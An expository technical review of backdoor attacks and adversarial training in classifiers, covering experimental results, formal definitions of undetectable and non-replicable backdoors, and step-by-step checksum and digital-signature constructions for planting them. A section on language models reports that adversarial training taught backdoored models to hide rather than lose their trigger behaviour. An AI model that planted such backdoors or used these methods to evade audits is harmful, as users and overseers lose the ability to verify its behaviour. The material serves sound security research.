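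Their explanation resembles the toy case. They mapped the pixels that most affected each network's answer, and found that the adversarially trained network relied more on large, visible features of the kind that people use. A patch is such a feature, and the attacker has made it a strong sign of the target class. Adversarial training also strengthened a trigger that is hard for a person to notice, which removed the blue from a small region. Its success on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.5% to 72.4%. This result seems to fit less well, but the toy case depends on the size of a change relative to the ball, not on its visibility, and setting a pixel's blue value to zero can be a large numerical change.

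The trade-off is smaller when the attack already works well after ordinary training. Weng and colleagues deliberately used a weak attack, with correct labels and a plain patch. When they mislabelled the poisoned images instead, the patch worked 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% on ImageNet after ordinary training, so robust training could hardly make the attack more successful. The trade-off therefore matters mainly when an attacker can alter images but not their labels, for instance because people check the labels.

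Weng and colleagues also report that robust training undermines methods for finding poisoned images in the training set. One such method trains a network on the suspect data and removes images that produce unusual activity inside it. On ImageNet with 1% of the data poisoned, 84.6% of the images it removed were poisoned when the network was trained ordinarily, compared with 13.1% when it was trained robustly. But the poisoned images were mislabelled in the ordinary training test and correctly labelled in the robust training test. Correctly labelled poisoned images are harder to find anyway, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from robust training.

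### Matching the allowed changes to the trigger

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the trade-off is only part of the explanation, because Weng and colleagues overlooked the effect of the ball's size. They trained networks on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and varied the size of the ball and the kind of change it contained. Besides the usual l-infinity and l2 balls, they used spatial changes, which move pixels slightly instead of altering their values, and "perceptual" changes, which are small as measured by a network that imitates human judgements of similarity.

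They tested four attacks. Two use patches, one a 3-by-3 checkerboard and the other a set of patches in the four corners of correctly labelled images. The other two change the whole image, either by blending in a faint picture of Hello Kitty or by smoothly warping the image. On CIFAR-10, they poisoned 0.5% of the data for the patch attacks and 5% for the whole-image attacks.

With l-infinity training at lower values of ε, the patch attacks behaved as Weng and colleagues had found. The checkerboard's success rate increased with ε and was still 100% at ε = 12/255, where accuracy on unchanged images had fallen to about 80%. At 16/255, its success rate dropped to nearly zero, but accuracy also fell to about 70%. The toy case doesn't predict a drop at this ε, because a checkerboard changes some pixels by far more than 16/255. Gao and colleagues observe the drop but don't explain it.

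Spatial training worked much better against the checkerboard, while l-infinity training worked well against the blended picture. Gao and colleagues also tried random changes of the same kinds to see whether the search for damaging changes was necessary.

| Trigger | Training | Accuracy, unchanged images | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | Ordinary | 94.82% | 100% |
| Checkerboard patch | Random spatial changes | 83.68% | 44.98% |
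| Checkerboard patch | Adversarial, spatial | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Blended picture | Ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended picture | Random noise | 86.92% | 56.86% |
| Blended picture | Adversarial, l-infinity 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |

Adversarial changes were far more effective than random ones at about the same accuracy. But each kind of adversarial training could fail against some triggers. With spatial training alone, the blended picture still worked as a trigger about 80% of the time. Gao and colleagues conjecture that moving pixels distorts a patch, so the network can't rely on its exact pattern, whereas small changes in brightness leave the patch recognisable.

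Because a trainer doesn't know which trigger to expect, one form of robust training combines spatial changes with l-infinity changes of up to 2/255. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, most of them with mislabelled images, it cut the average attack success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%, while average accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, attack success fell from 97.85% to 5.46% and accuracy from 75.89% to 56.18%. The most successful remaining attack on CIFAR-100 used a blended random pattern, which still worked 22.88% of the time. Many users would probably not accept losing nearly 20 percentage points of accuracy if they had no particular reason to suspect poisoning.

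### What reconciles the two findings

The two papers agree where their experiments overlap most closely. Both find that adversarial training strengthens the backdoor when the trigger is a patch on correctly labelled images and the trainer uses an l-infinity ball of the usual size (8/255). Gao and colleagues refute the more general claim that there must be a trade-off between robustness to adversarial examples and robustness to backdoors. Adversarial training protects against a backdoor when the ball contains changes that spoil the trigger and leave enough of the natural features intact.

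*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the choice of ball matters. In its dataset, each image is a handwritten digit stacked on top of a photograph, and either half is enough to identify the class. Ordinary networks learn only the digit, because it is easier. With random digits, one such network's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 49.1%, no better than guessing between two classes. Earlier researchers had found that adversarial training with a uniform ball of 0.3 per pixel didn't help. Tao and colleagues instead allowed any change to the digit and none to the photograph. The same type of network then reached 91.3% accuracy, and 91.2% with random digits. The digit is like a trigger that covers half the image, and this ball removed the network's dependence on it. But Tao and colleagues could only design the ball because they knew where the unwanted feature was.

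In the experiments by Weng and colleagues, adversarial training also made a watermark more effective, raising its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 84.2% to 90.9%. Yet l-infinity training nearly eliminated the backdoor that used a blended picture, which a watermark seems to resemble more than it does a patch. The labels may explain the difference. Weng and colleagues kept them correct, so the watermark never conflicted with the natural features during training, while the blended images had false labels. The two patterns may also have differed in strength. Neither paper varies labels and strength separately, so it is hard to say which matters more.

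Published accounts differ. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical paper, states as a general observation that robust models may become more vulnerable to backdoors. It cites Weng and colleagues and four other papers for this, but not Gao and colleagues. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, gives a more qualified account, in which spatial and hybrid adversarial training can suppress certain patch and transformation triggers.

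### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A newer attack still worked after l-infinity training, even though its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) computes the trigger as an adversarial perturbation that pushes many images towards the target class. Xu and Koffas measured the attack's success on CIFAR-10 before and after adversarial training for three types of network.

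| Network | Trigger success before | Trigger success after | Accuracy under PGD after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 98.04% | 89.69% | 62.24% |
| VGG16 | 90.10% | 85.78% | 59.75% |
| DenseNet121 | 81.07% | 64.30% | 58.66% |

Xu and Koffas conclude that adversarial training does not reduce the attack's success, although their figures show a fall of between 4 and 17 percentage points. The backdoor still works, which is evidence against any simple rule that l-infinity training stops whole-image triggers. The trigger may survive because its pattern, as Xu and Koffas describe it, carries real features of the target class, so a network can't easily learn to ignore it without also ignoring something useful. The result doesn't directly test the earlier findings on poisoned data, because the attacker here also controls the training process instead of only supplying data.

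The favourable results may also be too optimistic because of how researchers measure success. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) shows that a backdoored network usually responds to many patterns besides the one its attacker used in training. After some defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance level, other patterns still activated the backdoor more than 90% of the time. These defences repair a network after training, so the finding may not apply to networks that were robustly trained from the start. But Gao and colleagues tested only the original triggers, so the low success rates they found don't rule out that other patterns would have worked.

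An attacker who knows about the defence could also design poison to defeat it. Gao and colleagues tried this by optimising the poisoned images against a network undergoing adversarial training. The attack worked up to 48.68% of the time against ordinary training, but less than 3% of the time against adversarial training. They attribute the low success rate to the difficulty of the optimisation problem, so a better optimiser might succeed. They did at least consider an attacker who adapts to the defence. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the 183 papers on backdoor defences they reviewed did the same.

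More than 73% of the defences in the same review had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. When the reviewers ran 16 defences themselves, nearly all of those that worked on small datasets either failed to stop the backdoor on ImageNet or ruined the network's accuracy. The 16 did not include standard adversarial training, but Gao and colleagues experimented only on small photographs, so the combined method could well have the same problem.

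### Poisoned data without a trigger

Robust training has a much stronger record against a different kind of poisoning, in which the attacker wants to ruin the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attacker changes each training image slightly and keeps its label. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao and colleagues prove that robust training limits the damage. If the attacker moves each input by at most ε, then for any classifier h:

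ordinary loss of h on the original data ≤ robust loss of h on the poisoned data, with a ball of size ε

Each original image lies within ε of its poisoned version and has the same label. The robust loss on a poisoned image is the highest loss at any point within ε of it, so it is at least as high as the ordinary loss on the original image. A trainer who makes the robust loss small on the poisoned data therefore also makes the ordinary loss small on the original images, which they never saw.

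Experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. An ordinary network reached 94.62% accuracy when trained on clean images, but only 9.40% to 61.35% when trained on images poisoned by one of six attacks, each limited to changes of 8/255. Adversarially trained networks reached 82.84% to 86.74% when trained on the six poisoned datasets, about the same as the 85.18% they reached with clean data. One attack just added a fixed random pattern to every image of a class. Ordinary networks apparently learned the pattern and almost nothing else, but adversarial training removed their reliance on it, because the pattern was within the range of changes that the training covered.

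However, the theorem does not rule out a backdoor, because it limits the loss on unchanged inputs, and a backdoored classifier already has a low loss on those.

Training with a larger ball gives a more relevant guarantee. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the attacker moves each training input by at most ε and keeps its label, training with a ball of size 2ε is enough for robustness to changes of size ε on the original data. This is because an input changed by ε at test time is at most 2ε from its poisoned training version, so the larger ball contains it. The guarantee would also cover a backdoor if the attacker labels the poison correctly and changes no input by more than ε, in training or at test time. It doesn't cover a sticker, which changes the input by more than ε. It also requires the trainer to reach a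 low robust loss with the doubled ball, which is often impossible in practice.

### How poison can weaken robust training itself

The 2ε theorem addresses an attack introduced in the same paper. The attacker makes every training image slightly easier to classify by strengthening small features that already point to the correct label. In the toy case, this means enlarging the natural entry from 0.05 to 0.15. Training with ε = 0.1 can reduce the entry only to 0.05, which still has the right sign, so the classifier learns to rely on it. But in real inputs the entry is only 0.05, and a change of 0.1 reverses its sign. The trainer would need an ε of at least 0.15, the attacker's budget plus the natural size of the feature. Tao and colleagues prove that this sum is exactly the threshold for a version of the problem with random noise.

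A test on CIFAR-10 used poisoned changes of up to 8/255 and robust training with the usual ball of the same size. The poisoning raised accuracy on unchanged images from 82.17% to 88.07% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, from 46.99% to 35.44%. A user who checked only accuracy on unchanged images would think the data had improved. Increasing the ball to 14/255 raised accuracy under attack to 48.63% but lowered accuracy on unchanged images to 80.00%.

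This attack needs control over most of the data. When 80% of the images were clean, robustness was practically the same as with no manipulation. It also creates no backdoor, because the attacker holds no secret and anyone can exploit the weakness. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) mentions another attack on adversarial training, EntF, which alters correctly labelled images to mix up the features of different classes. In both cases, the trainer follows the agreed algorithm but still gets a less robust classifier than expected.

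### Aiming at both goals

Gao and colleagues designed their combined training to stop backdoors, and they report only its accuracy on ordinary inputs and how often the trigger works. They used an l-infinity ball a quarter of the usual size, so their training probably protects less against adversarial examples than standard adversarial training does. Niu and colleagues start with a network that already has a backdoor and try to make it robust to both backdoors and adversarial examples with one method.

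Niu and colleagues' method relies on a connection between adversarial examples and backdoors. When they attacked a clean CIFAR-10 network without aiming for a particular wrong label, the adversarial examples were spread about evenly over the classes. The same attack on a backdoored network put more than 40% of them in the backdoor's target class. The network's internal representations of these examples also resembled those of images with the trigger. Niu and colleagues suggest that the search for adversarial examples finds the units that respond to the trigger, because activating them is an easy way to change the network's answer.

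One defence generates adversarial examples from the backdoored network and continues training the network on them with their original labels. This has much the same effect as training it on correctly labelled images from many classes with the trigger added, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class. As the backdoor fades, the procedure turns into ordinary adversarial training. It works with a small dataset that may contain poisoned images, which it filters out repeatedly as the network improves. The filtering matters because, in adversarial training on the full poisoned dataset, the network keeps learning the link from the poisoned images.

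For a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.55% and raised accuracy under PGD from 0.24% to 59.35%. Accuracy on unchanged images fell only from 94.67% to 92.01%. The method kept trigger success below 1.5% for each of five attacks on CIFAR-10. In a separate robustness comparison, it reached 76.13% accuracy under PGD, against 77.49% for standard adversarial training. Both figures are above the best l-infinity result for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, so the test was probably much milder than RobustBench's. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the method can roughly match adversarial training than that it protects strongly. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* lists another method with the same two aims, by Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), which separates suspicious training data from the rest and combines this with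 adversarial training.

### Language models

In language models, a trigger can be a phrase or a piece of context in the prompt. Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) did this with models in which they had planted backdoors. The models stopped misbehaving on the prompts that the search had found, but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The training seems to have taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely. A year later, *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* also concluded that this kind of training hides backdoor behaviour rather than removing it. The result is close to what the image experiments would suggest, because the search never included the trigger. Such training also makes testing harder, because a developer who repeats the search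 afterwards will find fewer failures even though the backdoor still works.

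## Why would an undetectable backdoor defeat tests of robustness?

A user who receives a finished model from a malicious trainer had no control over how it was trained and can only test it. Before 2022, researchers used "undetectable" loosely for backdoors that evaded existing detectors. Goldwasser and colleagues gave the word a formal definition.

### What counts as a backdoor

Suppose a classifier has two labels, −1 for refusing a loan and +1 for approving it. An honest training algorithm, Train, draws examples from the data distribution and returns a classifier h. A backdoor is a pair of efficient algorithms, (Backdoor, Activate):

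- Backdoor draws examples from the same distribution and returns a classifier h̃ and a backdoor key, bk.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a changed input x′.

For every x in a chosen set S, the pair must satisfy two conditions:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The first condition limits the size of the trigger to γ, measured in the definition's norm. The second condition makes the answer flip. S can be the set of all inputs, in which case the key works on every loan application. A second version of the definition covers models that output a number between −1 and +1, such as a credit score. In that version, the key holder picks a target of −1 or +1, and Activate brings the output to within β of it.

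The second condition doesn't require the new answer to be wrong, but h̃ still makes a mistake within distance γ of x. If h̃ labels x correctly, x′ is an adversarial example. If h̃ labels x incorrectly, x itself is the mistake. So if S contains every input and the perturbation ball has radius γ or more, the robust accuracy of h̃ is 0%, even if its ordinary accuracy is 95%.

Honest and backdoored training both also take a security parameter, n, which sets how hard the secret is to find. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that inputs must be longer than n for this parameter to be meaningful in practice. If only 20 bits of a loan application could change, the bank could try all roughly one million versions and find the trigger without a key.

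### Undetectable compared with what?

An auditor can't say whether a classifier looks suspicious without knowing what an innocent one looks like. The definition therefore compares Backdoor with a particular Train. A backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, the classifiers that the two algorithms return are computationally indistinguishable. There are three forms, which differ in what the auditor can see:

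- White-box: the auditor sees a complete description of the classifier, such as all the weights and connections of a neural network.
- Black-box: the auditor can submit any inputs and see the answers, but nothing else.
- Statistic-access: the auditor sees only averages, over the data distribution, of some function of the classifier's answer and the correct label. The error rate is one such average. For a given set of functions, the averages for h and h̃ may differ by at most a fixed ε.

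White-box undetectability is the strongest kind. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that an auditor who has the weights can run every check that needs only queries, and many others.

The result can depend on the choice of Train. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024), honest trainers also scramble their networks before release, supposedly to protect trade secrets, and a backdoored network is then indistinguishable from an honest scrambled one. The result therefore doesn't apply to a bank that refuses scrambled networks. For a model that somebody has already trained, there may be no obvious standard of comparison. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) creates a standard by adding random noise to the weights of a single clean model,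 so its guarantee applies to an auditor who would accept those noisy copies as normal.

Some accounts define undetectability differently. In lecture slides from 2025, Sharan calls a backdoor white-box undetectable if an auditor with the weights cannot find an input on which the clean and backdoored classifiers disagree. Finding such an input is a different task from recognising a backdoored classifier. The simplest construction by Goldwasser and colleagues adds a component that overrides the classifier when an input carries a valid digital signature. An auditor reading the weights could spot this component and reject the model, but could not forge a signature to activate it. The backdoor is therefore white-box undetectable under Sharan's definition but only black-box undetectable under the original one.

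### Non-replicable backdoors

A backdoor can be undetectable until someone uses it, but using it can reveal the trigger. For example, the random-feature construction of Goldwasser and colleagues uses the same trigger for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the trigger is added can subtract to find the trigger and reuse it on other inputs. They call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing triggered examples doesn't help an observer make new ones.

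The formal definition compares two attackers, neither of whom has the key. Both receive h̃, but only the first can submit inputs to Activate and see the triggered versions. Each tries to produce two inputs within distance γ of each other that h̃ labels differently. The first attacker may not reuse a triggered input they were given, because pairing it with a nearby input would be too easy. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker of the first kind, some efficient attacker of the second kind succeeds at least as often, up to a negligible difference.

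Non-replicability requires only that seeing triggered examples doesn't noticeably improve an attacker's chance of finding a new adversarial example without the key. If the attacker succeeds 40% of the time without seeing them, the success rate after seeing them must not be noticeably higher. An absolute requirement, that nobody can find a new adversarial example without the key, would be simpler. But most classifiers have natural adversarial examples that anyone can find, so a backdoor in one of them could never meet it. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues use the absolute version in their lecture notes, where it must be hard to find such an input given only the backdoored model. Their version doesn't give the attacker triggered examples, so it wouldn't rule out a backdoor that others could exploit after seeing it used once.

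Under the comparative version of non-replicability, if anyone can already attack the classifier with certainty, every backdoor in it counts as non-replicable, because triggered examples can't improve on certainty. Non-replicability is most informative when honest training removes natural adversarial examples. In the signature construction, nobody without the key can find an input on which h and h̃ differ. If h has no adversarial examples, h̃ has one near every input, but only the key holder can find them.

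### The argument

Suppose Train returns robust classifiers, and an undetectable backdoor exists for Train whose triggers fit inside the perturbation ball and work on every input. Suppose also that a bank has an efficient test of robustness that honestly trained classifiers pass 99% of the time.

Backdoored classifiers, like honest ones, must pass about 99% of the time, even though every input to them has an adversarial example. If they passed only 60% of the time, an auditor could run the test and answer "backdoored" whenever a classifier failed. The auditor would give that answer for 40% of backdoored classifiers and 1% of honest ones, an advantage of 0.39. That would contradict undetectability, which means that no efficient auditor has more than a negligible advantage.

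Passing the test is therefore no evidence that a provider is honest. Suppose that 100 of 5,000 providers plant such a backdoor. About 99 of the 100 pass, as do 4,851 of the 4,900 honest providers. The malicious providers make up 2% of those who pass, the same share as before the test. Running more tests doesn't help, because a series of efficient tests is itself an efficient test. A stricter pass mark doesn't help either, because honest and backdoored classifiers would fail at the same rate.

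An undetectable backdoor could defeat robustness tests even if honest training produced classifiers that were only partly robust. Suppose a white-box undetectable backdoor existed for the algorithm that trained the best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench. That classifier scores about 75% under attack. A backdoored copy would typically get the same score because the attacks would miss the triggers, but its true robust accuracy could be zero.

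"Negligible" describes what happens as n grows, so the definition doesn't give a pass rate for a network of a particular size. The pass rate depends on how hard the underlying cryptographic problem is at that size. Some later definitions are weaker. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* requires only that the auditor's advantage shrinks towards zero. This could happen slowly and leave a measurable gap between the two pass rates.

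### Turning the argument around

The same reasoning works in the other direction. Suppose the bank can efficiently compute certificates from the weights, each covering all changes of size r or less to one input. The method must be sound, meaning it never issues a false certificate, even for a network designed to fool it. It may fail to certify some inputs that are safe.

Let p be the probability that an honestly trained classifier gets a certificate for radius r on a random test input. If a backdoored classifier has triggers that work on every input and have size γ ≤ r, it can't get a certificate on any input, because Activate always produces a change within r that alters the answer. An auditor who requests a certificate on one random test input, and answers "backdoored" if there is none, has an advantage of p. So the backdoor can be white-box undetectable only if p is negligible.

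This proof needs no cryptographic assumption, and p doesn't have to be close to 1. For example, Wong and Kolter's method certified roughly 94% of handwritten test digits on their robustly trained network. A network with a working trigger inside the same ball for every digit would get no certificates. A malicious trainer therefore can't hide such a backdoor from a user who runs the check on the delivered weights.

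Certificates are rarer on harder images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that, in one of its test settings, its method classified 35.52% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly with a certificate. That is still enough to expose a backdoor that works on every image. But the definition also allows a backdoor that works only on a smaller set S. If S contained only images that honest networks usually fail to certify, counting certificates wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because the number would hardly change. This doesn't prove that anyone can build such a backdoor, and a user would still be fully protected on each image that did get a certificate.

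The conditions on the certificate are demanding.

- It has to cover changes as large as the trigger.
- It has to be efficient. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that computing the exact worst case is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) calls exact verification a growing bottleneck. But the argument doesn't need an exact method, or one that succeeds on every network. A cheaper method is enough if it often certifies honest ones.
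- It has to be sound on the computer that runs the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks whose hidden behaviour depends on rounding or the order of calculations, which can fool verifiers that are sound in theory.

The argument also requires honest networks to be certifiable, which depends on the training algorithm. Melis and colleagues explain that adversarially trained networks are generally difficult to certify, even when they resist attacks well. If p is close to zero for an algorithm, the certificate test can't distinguish its honest networks from backdoored ones, and the argument leaves open whether an undetectable backdoor exists for that algorithm.

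### How general is the claim?

Goldwasser and colleagues write that their reasoning holds for "any conceivable robust learning algorithm that may be developed in the future". In the conference version of their paper, they add that a certifier that accepts every robust classifier and rejects all others would distinguish the robust classifier h from the backdoored h̃. They conclude that undetectable backdoors rule out efficient certifiers of this kind.

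This is right for an algorithm that has a white-box undetectable backdoor. But for a given training algorithm and trigger size, such a backdoor and an efficient certifier can't both exist, and the argument alone doesn't determine which, if either, exists. The claim about any conceivable algorithm therefore depends on someone being able to plant an undetectable backdoor for that algorithm.

A trivial example shows that the condition can fail. Suppose Train ignores its data and always returns the same small network, which refuses every loan, so no change to an application can alter its answer. An auditor who can read the weights can compare them with the known ones, so no white-box undetectable backdoor exists. But a black-box undetectable backdoor does exist, because a trainer could deliver a network that refuses every application except those with a valid digital signature. An auditor who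 can only query the network would see every application refused.

The claim holds in full for tests that only make queries. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every training algorithm has a black-box undetectable backdoor, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. So no efficient query-only test can both reject classifiers with a trigger near every input and usually pass honest ones. A bank that can only query a provider's model over the internet therefore can't verify its robustness by testing it, however robust the honest version is.

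White-box results are narrower. The 2022 paper gives them for two methods that build a simple classifier on random features, and Kalavasis and colleagues added training followed by scrambling. They consider it unlikely that anyone can plant white-box undetectable backdoors for arbitrary training procedures. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2022 paper, says more carefully that an attacker can plant cryptographically undetectable backdoors "in some cases". Sharan includes this qualification when he first states the result, but then concludes that no efficient algorithm can certify h as robust.

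It is also doubtful whether the main white-box construction from 2022 subverts a robust algorithm at all. As Bogdanov and colleagues point out, outsiders don't need the key to find strong adversarial examples in its classifiers. Anyone can check whether such a search has succeeded by measuring the change to the input and comparing the classifier's answers before and after. If the search succeeded on backdoored classifiers but failed on honest ones, it would reveal the backdoor, contradicting undetectability. So it should work about equally well on honest classifiers, which means they weren't robust either. The trainer can also train the final layer robustly, but this protects only against small changes to the features, and the trigger flips the sign of every feature at once. The construction proves that someone can hide a backdoor from an auditor who reads every weight, but not that they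 can do so when the algorithm's honest classifiers are robust.

### Which tests does the argument apply to?

The form of undetectability needed to defeat a test depends on what information the test uses. The table gives the weakest form that is enough, by definition, to make each kind of test useless.

| Test | What the auditor uses | Form of undetectability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out data | Average results on labelled examples | Statistic-access, with a small ε |
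| Attacks that only query the model | Answers to chosen inputs | Black-box |
| Attacks that use gradients, such as PGD | The weights | White-box |
| Inspection of the weights or internal activity | The weights, and sometimes the training data | White-box |
| Certificates computed from the network | The weights | White-box, which is impossible if honest networks often get certificates that cover the trigger |

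Held-out accuracy is the easiest test to pass, and even a crude backdoor can get through if its trigger is rare.

The table somewhat overstates how much attacks that use gradients help the auditor. A black-box undetectable backdoor could in principle have gradients that lead straight to a trigger. The signature construction doesn't, because no efficient search, even one that uses the weights, can find an input on which h and h̃ disagree. PGD can therefore find only adversarial examples that the honest classifier also has. A bank that uses the weights only to run attacks gains no protection against this backdoor, though it might find the signature check by examining the network's structure.

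Inspecting a model's weights or internal activity can detect many backdoors from poisoned data because the poisoned examples leave statistical traces. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning is therefore unlikely to produce a backdoor that is white-box undetectable. Their white-box constructions leave the data alone and change only the random numbers used in training. Detecting this change would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

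The definitions do not cover an auditor who supervises the training or supplies the random numbers. They also apply only if the auditor has not seen a triggered input. A bank that keeps its loan applications may receive one, and Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that it could then compare the model's output on that application with its outputs on nearby inputs. Nearly all of those inputs would lack a valid trigger, so a single approval among refusals would stand out.

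## How can a trainer plant a backdoor in any classifier?

A malicious trainer can train a classifier normally and then add a component that checks each input for a hidden pattern. The component overrides the classifier's output when the pattern is present and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The pattern must almost never occur by accident, but a small change to any input must be enough to create it.

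### A checksum as the hidden pattern

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a version that uses no cryptography. The trainer splits the d entries of the input into n groups and picks a secret string of n random bits. An entry counts as 1 if it is zero or positive, and as 0 if it is negative. A group's parity is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The hidden rule fires when every group's parity equals the matching bit of the secret string. The trainer also picks one entry of the input, and when the rule fires, the network outputs the sign of that entry instead of the classifier's answer.

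Each parity matches its secret bit with probability 1/2, so the rule fires on any given input with probability 1/2ⁿ. For n = 100, that is less than one in 10³⁰.

Suppose an input has 12 entries in three groups of four, the secret string is 1, 0, 1, and the last entry of group 3 carries the instruction. The classifier rejects the application, and the key holder wants it approved.

| Group | Secret bit | Signs before | Parity before | Signs after | Parity after |
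|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | + − + + | 1 | + − + + | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | − − + − | 1 | + − + − | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | + + − − | 0 | + + − + | 1 |

The key holder first makes the instruction entry positive, which also happens to correct the parity of group 3. Flipping any one entry in group 2 then corrects its parity, so two changes are enough. The worst case takes four changes, one to the instruction entry and then one in each group if all three parities are wrong. With n groups, the key holder never needs more than n + 1 changes. With only three groups, one input in eight would match the secret string by accident, so a real trainer would use far more groups. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a number such as 2,048, with a much longer input.

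These changes reverse the signs of entries but not their magnitudes. Goldwasser and colleagues regard them as small in both l0 and l-infinity if the inputs are bounded. That seems generous for some data, since an entry that goes from 0.9 to −0.9 moves across almost its whole range.

An auditor who can only query the model has almost no chance of finding the rule. Each query tests one combination of parities, so a million queries trigger the rule with probability at most 10⁶/2ⁿ, which is below 10⁻²⁴ for n = 100. The checksum is therefore already black-box undetectable, and this doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

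The checksum backdoor's weakness is that others can copy it. Anyone who can read the network can find the groups and the secret string. An observer who knows the groups but can't see the weights can recover the secret string by computing the parities of a single triggered input. An observer who doesn't know the groups can generally work out the rule from somewhat more than d varied examples using ordinary algebra, because parities obey linear equations. If the provider sold a profile-cleaning service based on a checksum, customers who pooled enough cleaned profiles could offer the service themselves.

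### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature lets one party mark a message in a way that anyone can check and nobody else can imitate. It consists of three algorithms:

- Gen produces a secret signing key, sk, and a public verification key, vk.
- Sign takes sk and a message, and returns a signature.
- Verify takes vk, a message and a signature, and accepts or rejects.

The construction needs a strongly unforgeable signature scheme. In such a scheme, an efficient attacker who knows vk and can get signatures on any messages they like has only a negligible chance of producing a new valid message-signature pair. A second signature on an already signed message counts as new. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which Bogdanov and colleagues describe as the minimal cryptographic assumption.

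Suppose the input is a string of d bits and signatures are n bits long, with d larger than n + 1. The trainer reads the input as three parts, (w, y, σ). The last n bits are σ, the bit before them is y, and everything else is w. The trainer takes any honest classifier h, runs Gen, and delivers this one:

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

The verification key is part of the delivered model, and the signing key is the backdoor key. To trigger the backdoor on an input, the key holder:

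1. sets y to 0 for the answer +1 or to 1 for the answer −1;
2. computes σ = Sign(sk, (w, y));
3. overwrites the last n + 1 bits of the input with y and σ.

The rest of the application, w, stays the same. The signature depends on w, so each application needs its own trigger, and a trigger copied from another application fails the check.

### Why outsiders can neither notice nor copy it

The two classifiers agree on every input that doesn't contain a valid signature. Suppose an efficient auditor could tell them apart by making queries. Then at least one query would have to contain a valid signature, with more than negligible probability. A forger could run the auditor's procedure, answer its queries with h, and test each query with the public key. The forger would then have a more than negligible chance of finding a valid signature without the signing key. That contradicts the security of the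 signature scheme, so no such auditor exists.

The argument proves more than black-box undetectability. The scheme is secure even against people who know vk, so someone who has all the weights, and therefore vk, still can't find an input on which h and h̃ disagree. The checksum lacks this property, because anyone who reads the secret string can trigger it.

To see why the backdoor is non-replicable, suppose an attacker has seen many triggered inputs and then finds a new pair of nearby inputs that h̃ labels differently. Neither input can carry a valid signature, because the attacker would have had to forge it. So h̃ gives the same answers as the honest classifier h on both inputs, and the attacker has found only an ordinary weakness of h.

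We still have to show that someone who has seen no triggered inputs could have found such a pair of inputs too. Goldwasser and colleagues have this second attacker generate a fresh pair of keys, swap the new verification key into a copy of the model, and run the first attacker's method on the copy. The second attacker holds the signing key for the copy, so they can make all the triggered inputs the method requires. The resulting pair of inputs contains no valid signature under either key, so it also works on the original model. The second attacker succeeds as often as the first, up to a negligible difference.

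The proof needs strong unforgeability because an attacker who could turn one valid signature into another for the same message would have a new triggered input. The paper's formal definition forbids the attacker to reuse a triggered input as the second member of the pair but not as the first. Read literally, this would let an attacker win by returning a triggered input first and its original second, so the proof also needs a slightly stricter rule that forbids reuse in both positions.

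### Any classifier, including a robust one

These proofs hold however the trainer obtained h. The trainer could run the agreed robust training honestly, without tampering with the data or the random numbers, and then add the signature check without looking at the data again. The delivered model would be as hard to attack as h for anyone without the signing key, but the key holder could still change its answer on any input.

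An outsider who only supplies poisoned data can't plant this backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose the hidden rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training installs the rule, the training algorithm has learned it from labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same algorithm and learn the rule too. Poisoned data therefore can't install a rule that such a defender would be unable to learn.

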